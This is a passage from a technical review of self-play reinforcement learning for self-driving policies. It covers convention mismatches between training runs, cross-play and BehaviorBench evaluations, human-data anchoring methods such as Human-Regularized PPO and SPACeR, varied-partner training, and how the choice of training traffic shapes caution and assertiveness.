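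Another useful experiment would train the ego vehicle among frozen copies of a policy that had finished self-play. If it learned to drive as well as it does among drivers that are still learning, the other drivers would need to be capable but would not need to keep learning. Engineers could then train in a stationary environment, where the single-agent guarantees hold, although someone would first have to run self-play to produce the traffic.

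The main test should use traffic that neither policy has trained in, such as the learned drivers in *nuPlan-R*, with replay and IDM as additional tests. Wang and colleagues, who train policies for new cities by self-play, did part of this by also testing their policies among replayed cars and among partners from separate training runs, and they report that the gains persisted. Researchers should also choose the saved version of each policy on separate scenes and repeat the training several times, because otherwise a difference of a few tenths of a point will mean little.

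The comparison should also include training that mixes learning and fixed drivers, since some engineers already do this. When Yin and colleagues add recorded traffic late in ARGUS's training, they keep self-play in two of every eight simulated environments. That stage also uses a lower learning rate and a different controller to move the car, so the recorded traffic might not be the only cause of a better score afterwards.

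## What happens when a self-play driver meets unfamiliar drivers

Drivers that learn together can settle on habits that keep them safe with one another but not with unfamiliar drivers. Testing a policy only with copies of itself can't reveal this, because every car has the same habits.

### Two populations at one merge

Suppose companies A and B each train cars by self-play on the merge example, then put them on the same road. A's cars have settled on "go and yield", while B's have settled on "wait and hold". A slightly different starting point is enough to cause this, as in the earlier calculation with two learners. Neither company saw any collisions in its own simulator.

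| | Through car from A | Through car from B |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car from A | Merges while the other yields | Crash |
| Merging car from B | Both hold back | Waits while the other passes |

If half the cars come from each company and they meet at random, a quarter of merges end in a crash and another quarter in a stall.

The merge has a third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomize. The merging car goes one time in 101, and the through car yields 100 times in 101. Going is then worth as much as waiting, and yielding as much as holding, so neither driver can gain by changing. Two populations that settled on this equilibrium could mix with no change in their results. But those results are poor, because both cars hold back in 98 per cent of merges, each car averages zero points, and one merge in 10,201 still ends in a crash. Learners also tend to drift away from this equilibrium. If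 through cars start to yield slightly more often, merging cars gain by going more often, which gives through cars even more reason to yield.

The table simplifies the danger. Cars on a real road can see each other moving and brake, so a mismatch may cause hesitation or a blocked junction more often than a crash. But a road network contains many situations that signs don't settle. If there were ten, and each training run picked one of two conventions at random for each, two runs would agree on all ten only once in 1,024 times. Runs that share maps, rewards or a starting policy should agree more often.

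The Tartu policy often lets side-road cars go first even though they have a stop line, which could cause this kind of mismatch with people. If the policy were driving the side-road car, it would often pull out in front of a driver who was not planning to slow down, and in the main-road car, it would often stop for someone already waiting at the line.

Sisask and colleagues did not test those pairings, but they saw the policy fail in similar ways among the rule-based cars in CARLA. Sometimes it pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one. Both cars braked in time, but neither then moved to clear the road. Standoffs like this and stops in tight turns blocked the policy in 17 per cent of scenarios. In 11 per cent of the 56 Waymax failures they examined, the policy moved into another car's lane and that car hit it. They conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles to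 cooperate.

### Cross-play

Researchers encountered this problem in cooperative games before studying it in driving. Lerer and Peysakhovich, in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), looked for ways to make self-play reach a convention a group already uses. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) explains that self-play reaches the group's convention from only some starting points, and that adding examples of the group's behaviour enlarges that set. Wang and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2020) for the concern that agents from separate training runs may fail when paired. *SPACeR* (2025), which cites Carroll and colleagues (2019) on agents that learn with copies of themselves, warns that driving policies trained to maximize reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

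Cross-play tests for this by training the same method several times, changing only the random seed, and then pairing the resulting drivers in every combination. Five runs give 25 pairings, five with a driver among its own copies and 20 with a driver among those from another run. If each run in the merge example picked one of the two conventions at random, all five pairings of copies would succeed and about half of the others would fail.

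Cross-play only detects conventions that differ between runs. If every run learns to go first when merging, but local drivers expect merging cars to wait, the policies will pass the test and still be unsafe on the road. Researchers therefore also need to test with partners they did not train in the same way.

### BehaviorBench

BehaviorBench, a benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, tests a driver in eight kinds of traffic. Its main test set contains 1,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset, chosen by a score for how much the human driver had to interact with others. The largest part of the score, 30 per cent, depends on how many other road users' paths crossed the human's, and another 20 per cent depends on how long the human spent less than three seconds from a possible collision. Scenes that require neither a turn nor a lane change lose half their score.

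In each scene, the planner under test drives one car and a single traffic model drives the other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings. The drive ends when the ego vehicle reaches its goal, hits something or leaves the road. Its score is

(1 − at-fault collision) · (1 − off-road) · goal · (0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · alignment + 0.3 · centring)

The first three terms are each 0 or 1, so a drive that fails any of them scores 0. Comfort falls with harsh acceleration and jerks. Alignment is the share of the drive in which the car points within 15 degrees of the lane's direction. Centring falls as the car strays from the middle of the lane. The published scores are averages multiplied by 100.

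Distelzweig and colleagues trained a planner by self-play with PPO for 100 billion steps, which took about 20 hours on eight GPUs. The reward depended only on reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. They compared the planner with PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from nuPlan, which generates 15 IDM paths at different target speeds and picks the best. The self-play scores below are averages over three training runs. The last two columns come from a more detailed breakdown, in which the self-play planner scores slightly higher than those averages.

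| Traffic | Self-play planner | PDM-Closed | Self-play: goals reached | Self-play: at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.45 | 29.23 | 96.9% | 0.5% |
| SMART | 47.23 | 30.44 | 81.5% | 4.6% |
| Aggressive | 46.47 | 20.76 | 79.3% | 3.6% |
| IDM | 45.08 | 24.11 | 80.2% | 4.0% |
| Normal | 42.57 | 14.02 | 73.7% | 5.0% |
| Mixed styles | 42.57 | 12.69 | 73.3% | 5.0% |
| Cautious | 40.14 | 8.42 | 69.6% | 5.1% |
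| Replayed humans | 37.07 | 20.68 | 63.7% | 21.2% |

SMART is the network trained on human recordings. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are the same self-play network with different reward weights, and the mixed traffic contains all three.

Among self-play traffic, the planner scores close to the maximum its driving style allows. With its average comfort, alignment and centring there, it would score about 62 points even if it reached every goal. In every other kind of traffic, it reaches fewer goals and causes at least seven times as many collisions.

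Part of that difference arises because self-play traffic is easier for the other planners too. PDM-Closed scores 5.1 points more among self-play cars than among IDM cars, the plain IDM planner gains 5.5, and the self-play planner gains 14.4. If the first two gains indicate how much easier the traffic is, a little over a third of the self-play planner's gain comes from easier traffic and the rest from familiarity with it.

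More self-play training did not steadily reduce the policy's at-fault collisions with IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved throughout the 100 billion training steps. Collisions with self-play cars stayed near zero, while at-fault collisions with IDM cars stayed about ten times as frequent. The gap was wider for a second policy whose reward also covered comfort and lane-keeping. Self-play training gave little signal for improving among IDM cars, because the policy rarely crashed in the traffic it was learning from.

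Cautious traffic causes a stall similar to the one at the merge. In one scene, a cautious car stops at the entrance to a junction and stays there for the whole drive to let others pass, although the human in the recording drove straight in. Such a car can block a planner that trained with cars that moved off promptly. The cautious cars are also limited to 10 m/s, so the planner may miss some goals just because it is stuck behind slow traffic.

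### Better than the rule-based planner, but at what?

The self-play planner beats PDM-Closed in all eight kinds of traffic on the interactive scenes. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and among IDM cars it reaches only 24.8 per cent of its goals. But it causes fewer collisions there, at 1.7 per cent compared with 4.0 per cent for the self-play planner. On this benchmark, either a missed goal or a collision reduces the score for the drive to zero.

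Different payoffs can reverse the ranking. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and an at-fault collision loses 100, as in the merge example, the self-play planner averages −3.2 points per drive among IDM cars and PDM-Closed averages −1.5. Among the more familiar self-play cars, the self-play planner does better, averaging 0.5 points to PDM-Closed's −0.6.

Among replayed humans, SMART scores 38.29 when used as a planner, slightly more than the self-play planner's 37.07. Distelzweig and colleagues write that, apart from their own hybrid planner, self-play leads in every kind of traffic, but SMART's score here is an exception. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation across the self-play planner's three runs (3.13), so it doesn't establish that SMART is better. SMART learned by copying recordings from the same dataset, which may help it among replayed cars.

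A self-play planner trained on nuPlan's maps scored 67.24 on nuPlan's Val14 set with IDM traffic, compared with 92.13 for PDM-Closed. Unfamiliar traffic explains only part of the gap.

| Val14 measure | Self-play planner | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress along the route | 92.26 | 90.26 |
| Avoiding collisions | 91.46 | 97.90 |
| Safety margin in time | 62.52 | 93.83 |
| Comfort | 39.18 | 94.72 |

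The self-play planner drives slightly further than PDM-Closed and collides more often, but it falls furthest behind on comfort and safety margins, neither of which was in its reward. A planner can therefore score poorly on Val14 because it drives roughly, even if it negotiates well with other cars.

Distelzweig and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses PDM-Closed by default and switches to the self-play policy when every path from PDM-Closed scores zero. This raised the score among IDM cars to 57.10 and cut at-fault collisions to 0.8 per cent. Among replayed humans, the hybrid still caused a collision in 11.5 per cent of scenes.

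### A Boston driver in Singapore

Wang and colleagues used self-play, in a method they call NOMAD, to prepare a policy for a city where they had no examples of human driving. They first trained a network to copy human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston. They then placed simulated cars on a map of Singapore, where people drive on the left, and gave each car a goal. A shared policy that started as a copy of the Boston network drove all the cars for a billion steps, with a penalty for departing too far from that network's behavior. They took Singapore's traffic density from recordings but did not train on anyone's movements there.

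The test used 800 recorded Singapore scenes, in which each car had nine seconds to come within 2 m of its goal. The original Boston policy succeeded 42 per cent of the time, and the adapted policy succeeded between 87 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the saved version. A network trained only to copy Singapore drivers from 3,200 scenes reached 55 per cent.

Most of the improvement came from learning the roads. Failures in which the car left the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of drives, which accounts for about 70 per cent of the total gain, while collision failures fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. Mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right raised the original policy's success rate by less than two percentage points, so driving on the left was not the main difficulty.

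In all of these tests, the policy drove every moving vehicle. Wang and colleagues then let it drive only one car and replayed the others from recordings. Its success rate fell but stayed well above the original policy's. The same happened when they adapted a Singapore policy to Boston and to Pittsburgh. They graph the replay results but do not state the size of the drop. The policy's driving also looked more human with replayed traffic, perhaps because sensible reactions to human traffic tend to resemble human reactions.

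### Lost conventions or cars that can't react

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost conventions. During training, the policy learned when other cars would make room for it, and the replayed cars follow different habits. But replay would cause collisions even if the policy knew the local convention perfectly. Suppose drivers in Singapore always let the first car to reach a narrow gap go through. In the recording, the ego vehicle's human driver arrived second and waited. If the policy drives slightly faster and arrives first, a real driver would let it through, but the replayed car keeps going and hits it.

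Their cross-play test helps to separate these explanations because cars from another training run can react. They trained NOMAD five times for each pair of cities and tried all 25 pairings of those runs. For the Singapore version with the highest success rate, the average was 94.3 per cent whether the cars drove among copies of themselves or among cars from other runs. Across the three pairs of cities, the success rate among cars from other runs never fell by more than half a percentage point in any of the 48 comparisons.

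The result makes it unlikely that each run invented its own convention. But all five runs started from the same imitation policy, and the penalty kept them close to it, so they probably shared a convention from the start. Wang and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the stable results. Singapore's drivers may have a different convention, and cross-play can't detect that.

The traffic was also too sparse to test conventions thoroughly. The density settings for the simulated Singapore traffic give an average of about one moving car per 2.2 km of lane. Many cars would rarely have had to decide who went first, so a policy with a poor convention could still reach most of its goals.

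BehaviorBench offers a rough way to separate the effects of unfamiliar habits and missing reactions, because it includes SMART, a reactive model of human drivers, as well as replay. Moving from self-play traffic to SMART traffic changes the other drivers' habits but still lets them react, and it lowers the self-play planner's goal-reaching rate by 15.4 percentage points. Moving from SMART to replay removes the reactions and lowers the rate by another 17.8 points, so the two causes matter about equally for reaching the goal. The at-fault collision rate rises by 4.1 points in the first step and 16.6 in the second, so about four-fifths of the increase comes from the switch to replay.

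This split is only approximate, because SMART does not drive exactly like the people in the recordings. The simulator also has no traffic lights or stop signs, so replayed cars cross junctions when their light was green, but the planner gets no information that its own light would have been red. The fault rules add to the problem because they usually treat the ego vehicle as not at fault when a car hits it from behind, but as at fault when it drives into a car ahead, even if a real driver in that car would have stopped in time.

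The 21.2 per cent collision rate among replayed human drivers is therefore probably much higher than it would be among real drivers. The 4.6 per cent rate in SMART traffic is harder to dismiss, because those cars could react and the planner still caused about nine times as many collisions as in self-play traffic.

Researchers could split NOMAD's drop in success rate in the same way by testing it in SMART traffic. They could also run both of NOMAD's tests on the original Boston policy, which never took part in self-play. If that policy's success rate fell just as much when the other cars were replayed, the replayed cars' failure to react would be enough to explain NOMAD's drop, even if NOMAD hadn't lost any conventions.

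### Why GigaFlow did better

GigaFlow also trained by self-play, yet it scored 93.8 on the Val14 test, compared with 67.24 for the BehaviorBench planner, and collided in only 0.43 per cent of Waymax scenes. Its tests were easier in one respect because versions of IDM drove the other cars. The results are therefore comparable to the IDM row in BehaviorBench. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues published no results for traffic like that in the SMART or replay rows.

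The scenes were also more ordinary. The BehaviorBench planner's at-fault collision rate among IDM cars was 1.4 per cent on 1,000 randomly chosen Waymo scenes, compared with 4.0 per cent on the interactive ones. Even the lower rate is more than three times GigaFlow's, although GigaFlow's includes collisions that were not its fault.

GigaFlow's training probably explains some of the remaining difference. Its random reward weights and inattentive drivers made it safer to watch what the other car does than to assume a fixed response. In the merge example, suppose half the through cars yield and half hold. On average, a merging car that always goes loses 49.5 points, one that always waits gets zero, and one that goes only after seeing the through car slow down gains half a point.

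Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested how their self-play policy responds to another driver by changing what one nearby car did and keeping everything else the same. The policy turned left across oncoming traffic when the approaching car yielded, and waited when it didn't. It overtook a car that stopped ahead, and moved briefly into the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater. These are selected examples with scripted cars, but they show that the policy's choices depend on what the other driver is doing.

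Random reward weights may not prepare a self-play driver for unfamiliar drivers without a great deal of training. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their aggressive, normal and cautious drivers with such weights for 100 billion steps. When the normal driver controlled the ego vehicle among IDM cars, it caused a collision in 3.7 per cent of the interactive scenes, compared with 4.0 per cent for the planner trained with a single fixed reward. GigaFlow's policy trained for a trillion steps, each three times as long, so it had about 30 times as much simulated driving. It also trained with noisy observations and imperfect control of the car, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of scale.

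A policy that predicts other drivers well still depends partly on them. Sisask and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the collisions during their own training involved at least one driver with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range, although such drivers would appear in only 19 per cent of random pairs. The other driver's collision penalty made little difference.

GigaFlow's policy also got stuck in CARLA, where gridlock caused by the simulator's own cars accounted for a third of its infractions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the benchmark, and the simulated cars may well have left no way through. But a car on a real road would also need a way to get past drivers who refuse to move.

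## Making self-play compatible with people: human data and varied partners

A driving policy trained by self-play tends to rely on its copies behaving as they do in training. Researchers can add a little human driving data to the training so that the copies learn to drive more like people. They can also vary how the surrounding traffic behaves, so that the policy learns to cope with behavior it can't predict.

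### A penalty for departing from human driving

To add human data, engineers first train a network by behaviour cloning on recorded driving and then freeze it. This network is called the human anchor. It gives a probability τ(a | o) that a person who observed o would take action a. The policy π then trains by self-play as usual, but with an extra term in the loss that training tries to reduce:

loss = PPO loss + λ · average of KL(τ ‖ π)

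KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ_a τ(a | o) · log( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two networks give every action the same probability, and grows as their probabilities diverge. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers the situations the policy reaches during self-play, including ones no recorded driver faced.

The order of the two networks matters. KL(τ ‖ π) weights each action by how often a person would take it, so it penalizes a policy for leaving out things that people do. KL(π ‖ τ) uses the policy's own frequencies as weights and penalizes actions that people hardly ever take. Suppose people yield half the time and the policy yields 99% of the time. Then KL(τ ‖ π) is 1.61 and KL(π ‖ τ) is 0.64. The two values swap if people yield 99% of the time and the policy yields half the time.

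A simplified version of the merge example shows how the penalty can change a convention. Suppose a crash costs 1 point instead of 100, and that the merging car goes, and the through car yields, with the same starting probability p. Without human data, the pair settles on "go and yield" if p starts above 50 per cent and on "wait and hold" if it starts below. Now add an anchor copied from people who go and yield 90 per cent of the time, with λ at 0.075. Each car then changes its probability in proportion to

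(2p − 1) + 0.075 · (0.9 − p) / (p(1 − p))

The first term comes from the reward and the second from the anchor. The dividing line drops from 50 to about 43 per cent, so more starting points lead to the human convention. But a pair that starts at 40 per cent still drifts towards "wait and hold". Its p stops falling near 8 per cent because the anchor's pull grows without limit as p approaches zero. The merging car then goes in 8 per cent of merges while the through car usually holds, and about 7 per cent of merges end in a crash. With KL(π ‖ τ), whose pull grows much more slowly, p would fall to about one in 70,000. A weak anchor can move an undecided policy towards the human convention, but it may do harm if the policy has already settled on a different one.

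### Human-Regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) brought this method to driving as Human-Regularized PPO in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They cloned the anchor from 30 minutes of driving in the Waymo dataset and used KL(τ ‖ π). The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, but a car that crashed or left the road disappeared and could no longer earn it.

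They trained on 200 scenes and tested on 10,000 others. The table gives percentages of vehicles.

| Policy | Goals reached among copies | Collisions among copies | Goals reached among replayed drivers | Collisions among replayed drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 85.7 | 8.9 | 67.4 | 27.3 |
| Self-play with human anchor | 86.7 | 6.4 | 76.3 | 14.7 |
| Trained among replayed drivers, with human anchor | 76.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 | 11.4 |
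| Human anchor alone | 49.2 | 14.1 | 44.0 | 14.4 |

The penalty nearly halved collisions with replayed drivers without reducing how often the cars reached their goals. In a sample of 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky saw the anchored cars keep more distance from others and anticipate the recorded drivers better. Training among replayed drivers with the same penalty led to even fewer collisions, but the cars reached their goals less often. In replayed traffic, the anchored self-play policy left the road in 9.3 per cent of cases, compared with 7.0 per cent for the policy trained without human data.

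Cornelisse and Vinitsky leave open whether the method reliably leads to human conventions. Others had used similar penalties in board games, where researchers know the true reward. In driving, the penalty also has to make up for everything the reward leaves out, such as comfort and lane discipline.

### SPACeR and a stronger reference

*SPACeR*, from October 2025, replaces the small anchor with a large traffic model of the same type as SMART. This reference model predicts the next movement of every road user from the whole scene, while the policy it guides uses only information from within 50 m of one car. The policy has roughly 65,000 parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the reference model.

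*SPACeR* penalizes KL(π ‖ τ), where τ is the reference model, and adds log τ(a | o) to the reward for each action. Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty. On the Waymo test that compares simulated road users with recorded ones, a policy trained with only the task reward scored 0.70. Adding the KL penalty raised the score to 0.73, while adding the log-likelihood reward instead lowered it to 0.69. That reward is highest for the most likely human action, so it discourages variety even where people's actions vary.

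The full method scored 0.741, compared with 0.716 for the researchers' version of Human-Regularized PPO and 0.710 for self-play without human data. A weak reference model was nearly as useful as a strong one. With a small reference model that scored only 0.64 itself, the policy reached 0.73 because self-play corrected many of the reference's mistakes.

The Waymo score measures resemblance to recorded driving, so a safe manoeuvre can lower it. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park while the policy carried straight on without touching the kerb, and the policy received a low mark for its use of the map. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a policy can share a junction with people. Pedestrians and cyclists followed their recordings while the main policy trained, so some of the policy's human habits may have come from them rather than the reference.

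### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data the anchor needs. A much faster simulator let them train each policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The policy controlled every road user, including pedestrians and cyclists. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They went back to using KL(τ ‖ π), with λ at 0.075. They cloned the anchors from between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving by the human drivers of Waymo's own vehicles.

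In the main test, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 unfamiliar scenes while all other road users followed the recording. Success means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. All figures are percentages.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 2.7 ± 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 96.7 ± 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 3.9 ± 0.6 | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 94.1 ± 0.7 |
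| 30 minutes | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 96.8 ± 0.6 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 97.3 ± 0.5 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 ± 0.3 | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 97.6 ± 0.5 |

Half an hour of driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, a drop more than twice the combined error. The error bars are too wide to show whether more data helped further. The published settings list a single random seed, so the error bars probably don't include variation between training runs.

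The anchored policy's remaining collisions were also milder. Of these, 2.0 per cent changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3 per cent of collisions under the policy trained without human data. A SMART model trained on the whole dataset, about 52 days of driving, caused collisions in 1.6 per cent of scenes.

Overall success barely changed because other failures offset the gain. With 30 minutes of data, the car left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes instead of 0.6. Collisions that were not its fault (the second column minus the first) rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. Replay probably explains much of the rise in these collisions. The anchored policy took 6.4 seconds to complete an average drive, compared with 3.8 for the other policy, so replayed cars had more time to hit it. The extra departures from the road may come from the anchor. Driving on its own in replayed traffic,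 the 30-minute anchor succeeded in only 37 per cent of scenes, and KL(τ ‖ π) heavily penalises the policy for dropping the anchor's mistakes entirely.

The method also depends on more recorded data than the 30 minutes of human driving. Self-play took its maps, starting positions and goals from 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues count these as scenario data, which they describe as cheaper to collect than driving demonstrations. The scenes matter at least as much as the anchor, because with only ten of them the at-fault collision rate was about 14 per cent with or without human driving data.

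### What the anchor buys in traffic that reacts

Some of the improvement may come from the anchored policy staying closer to the recorded human's position, where replayed drivers leave room. Along the direction of travel, it was 5.6 m from the human on average, compared with 13.3 m for the policy trained without human data.

Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies among replayed drivers. When tested with replayed drivers, these policies caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes, fewer than any anchored self-play policy, but they caused more when driving among copies of themselves, at 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. Training with replays is evidently the best preparation for a replay test, whether or not the policy can deal with people who react.

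The researchers tested the policies among both replayed and IDM cars on the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. Half an hour of human data lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9 ± 0.5 to 2.6 ± 0.4 per cent among replayed cars, but only from 3.8 ± 0.4 to 2.8 ± 0.4 per cent among IDM cars, which can brake. With three hours of data, the IDM figure was 3.6 ± 0.4 per cent, about the same as with none. IDM cars don't drive like people, so this test doesn't measure human compatibility either, but it suggests that less than half of the gain in replay carries over to rule-based traffic that can make room.

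### Varying who else is on the road

To vary the partners, researchers usually start by giving each simulated driver hidden random reward weights, as in GigaFlow. *SHRED* also varies each road user's size and handling, and gives the policy memory so it can, in principle, adjust to what another driver has just done.

*SHRED* used no recorded driving and scored 0.721 on a later version of the Waymo resemblance test. It measured 0.717 for *SPACeR* and 0.690 for Human-Regularized PPO on the same test. Its simulated road users varied by 5.4 m between runs of the same scene on its own measure, compared with 1.4 m for *SPACeR*. This variation makes them more useful as practice partners, provided the extra behaviour is plausible.

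The variety also helped the ego vehicle. On the 80 official scenes of interPlan, the policy scored 67.50, while one trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.19. On a broader set of 335 scenes, the gap was smaller, with scores of 70.14 and 66.65.

The separate rewards in *SHRED* contain a lot of human knowledge for a supposedly data-free method. They lead pedestrians to prefer pavements and crossings, and cyclists to keep towards the edge of the lane. *SHRED* acknowledges that right-of-way customs may not emerge if the reward leaves them out. Random reward weights can produce an impatient driver, but they're unlikely to produce a shared custom such as flashing headlights to let someone in.

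Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, apply the same idea to motorways, using cars and articulated lorries with different target speeds and accelerations. In 512 recorded German scenes, 96.3 per cent of their vehicles reached their goals without causing a collision, compared with 26.6 per cent for an earlier self-play method designed for city traffic. This is little evidence of how well the vehicles would drive among people, because one policy appears to have driven every vehicle. Qiu and colleagues also changed the network, the rewards and the training schedule, and none of their ablations removes the variety among vehicles, so the results don't isolate its effect.

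Another option is to train the policy with a population of separate policies, so that it has to watch what each partner does. The partners need different conventions, though, and the frozen copies in *CounterPlay*, which came from the same training run, brought no gain. Partners from independent runs should differ more, but each requires another training run, and the local human custom may still not be among their conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest sometimes letting the human anchor drive the other cars. Such partners would have human habits and could react, although an anchor that drives as badly as the 30-minute one would also teach the policy to expect many crashes.

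Engineers can also choose scenes in which the policy still has something to learn. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, score each scene by

p · (1 − p)

where p is the share of vehicles that reach their goals. A scene that half of them solve scores 0.25, while one that 99 per cent solve scores about 0.01 and comes up less often. Choosing scenes by how much the policy could learn from them brought it to a 99 per cent success rate a billion steps earlier than random selection, in 77 per cent less time. The policy meets difficult encounters more often this way, but its partners are still copies of itself.

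### Retrying failures in another style

The main method in *CounterPlay*, from September 2026, is to retry failed drives from an earlier point, using other driving styles. During the extra billion steps of training, the simulator saves the state of the traffic every half second. When a car fails, the system compares the value network's predictions of future reward for the states saved in the last six seconds. It restarts from the latest state whose prediction is at or above the midpoint between the highest prediction and the one at the moment of failure. For example, if the prediction peaked at 0.8 and had dropped to 0 at the failure, the retry begins at the last saved state with a prediction of at least 0.4.

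From there, the simulator runs six branches. One repeats the original driving style, and the other five each use a different style, from cautious to aggressive. The surrounding cars keep their own styles and respond to what happens in each branch. All branches share the same random draws, so less of the difference between them is due to chance.

A retry counts only if the car reaches its goal safely. It is rejected if another vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it would not have done so in the original style, or does so earlier. The simulator then repeats the comparison with new random draws. About 41 per cent of the restarts produced an acceptable retry, and 88 per cent of those passed the repeat comparison. Finally, a KL penalty trains the policy to drive at its normal setting as it did in the successful retry.

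*CounterPlay* tested this in the eight kinds of traffic in BehaviorBench and compared it with other uses of the same billion steps, including ordinary self-play and a version that added a human anchor modelled on the 30-minute study. These are the scores on the highly interactive tasks.

| Traffic | More self-play | Self-play with human anchor | Retried failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 50.92 | 44.91 | 59.73 |
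| Another self-play policy | 65.27 | 62.96 | 73.53 |
| SMART | 56.82 | 59.83 | 65.53 |
| Replayed humans | 53.53 | 55.69 | 63.51 |
| Aggressive | 69.47 | 68.02 | 76.44 |
| Normal | 61.93 | 65.35 | 70.22 |
| Cautious | 51.00 | 51.72 | 56.65 |
| Mixed styles | 60.58 | 61.02 | 67.30 |
| Mean | 58.69 ± 0.06 | 58.69 ± 0.94 | 66.61 ± 0.14 |

Retrying failures gained 7.9 points over ordinary self-play here and 7.7 on randomly chosen tasks. The four kinds of traffic listed just before the mean come from the original policy's own network, so they are fairly familiar. The average gain was 6.9 points with those four and 8.9 with the other four, which suggests that the improvement does not depend on familiar partners.

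Most of the improvement came from cars that used to wait until time ran out. The retrained policy completed 45.9 per cent of those tasks, compared with 4.9 per cent after more self-play. Safety improved less, and at the normal setting the retrained policy caused a collision in 2.57 ± 0.29 per cent of drives, compared with 2.17 ± 0.14 per cent for ordinary self-play. Based on the published breakdown of outcomes, the retrained policy completed about 79 per cent of tasks safely and ordinary self-play about 69 per cent. On those figures, the retrained policy is preferable only if avoiding one at-fault collision is worth less than about 26 completed drives. This trade-off disappears at a setting halfway between normal and aggressive, where the retrained policy scored higher and had fewer collisions, at 1.79 per cent compared with 2.75.

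The human anchor did not change the mean score on these tasks. It raised scores in the two kinds of traffic that come from human recordings, SMART and replay, and lowered them among IDM cars. This pattern did not hold on randomly chosen tasks, where the anchor raised the mean from 68.20 to 69.89 but the score among replayed humans fell from 66.09 to 62.74.

This comparison disadvantages human data in one respect, because *CounterPlay* added the penalty only after 100 billion steps, when the policy had presumably settled on its conventions, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues applied it from the first step. In the merge example, adding the penalty that late leaves the drivers with a mixture of two conventions. A fairer test would use each method throughout training, or combine them by retrying the failures of a policy trained with the penalty from the start.

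### Testing with people who can respond

These tests all took place in simulators without live human drivers, and in most of them the "humans" were recordings. In replay, a gap opens at the recorded moment whatever the policy does, so a policy with human timing can drive into it. The test can't show whether the policy would have got the other driver to make room, or would have backed off if that driver had refused.

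SMART traffic can respond, but because it learned from recordings, its reaction to a car that pushes in is partly a guess.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real driving can settle whether a policy is compatible with people, and they suggest testing it alongside people in virtual reality instead. Sadigh and colleagues' experiment with ten drivers in a simple simulator shows that the basic set-up is practical. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall in the at-fault collision rate from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent would take about 1,100 encounters per policy. At nine seconds each, that is less than three hours of driving in total, or 50 encounters each for 22 people. The test would need more encounters than this, because encounters with the same person are not independent.

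People would probably also brake in time to prevent many of the crashes that occur in replay. Researchers would therefore need to measure how hard each person had to brake, how long both cars hesitated and who went first.

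## Caution, assertiveness and influence on real roads

How developers model other road users in training affects how long a car waits among real people and how hard it makes them brake.

### From training traffic to driving style

In log replay, a gap exists only if the recorded drivers left one, so a policy trained that way doesn't learn that other drivers may make room. Among people, it may wait for far more space than it needs. Waiting had a reward of zero in the merge table, but on a real slip road it can be dangerous. Suppose traffic in the main lane travels at 25 m/s and the merging car accelerates at 2.5 m/s². If the merging car arrives at 20 m/s, it matches the traffic after 2 seconds, and a car behind it in the main lane gains only 5 m. If it has stopped at the end of the slip road, it needs 10 seconds and the car behind gains 125 m, which makes the merge much harder. The stopped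 car also blocks the slip road, and a driver behind who expected it to keep moving may run into it.

A policy trained among IDM cars, or a planner that assumes others will yield, tends to make the opposite mistake and take gaps that are too small. This saves time on almost every trip because the driver behind is usually paying attention.

In self-play, the other cars react as quickly as the policy does. GigaFlow's drivers choose a new action every 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car pulls out at 8 m/s, 8 m ahead of a car that is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². If a copy of the policy is driving the rear car and starts braking after 0.3 seconds, it closes 6.2 m of the gap before the speeds match, so it avoids a collision. A person who takes a second to respond would need a gap of 11.1 m, and hits the merging car at a relative speed of about 6 m/s.

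These are only tendencies, because the reward and the mix of drivers matter too. The self-play policy in *CounterPlay* trained among cars that could respond, yet it often waited until time ran out. GigaFlow's inattentive drivers give its policy an incentive to leave more room than it would need among perfect copies of itself.

### Fault and avoidable crashes

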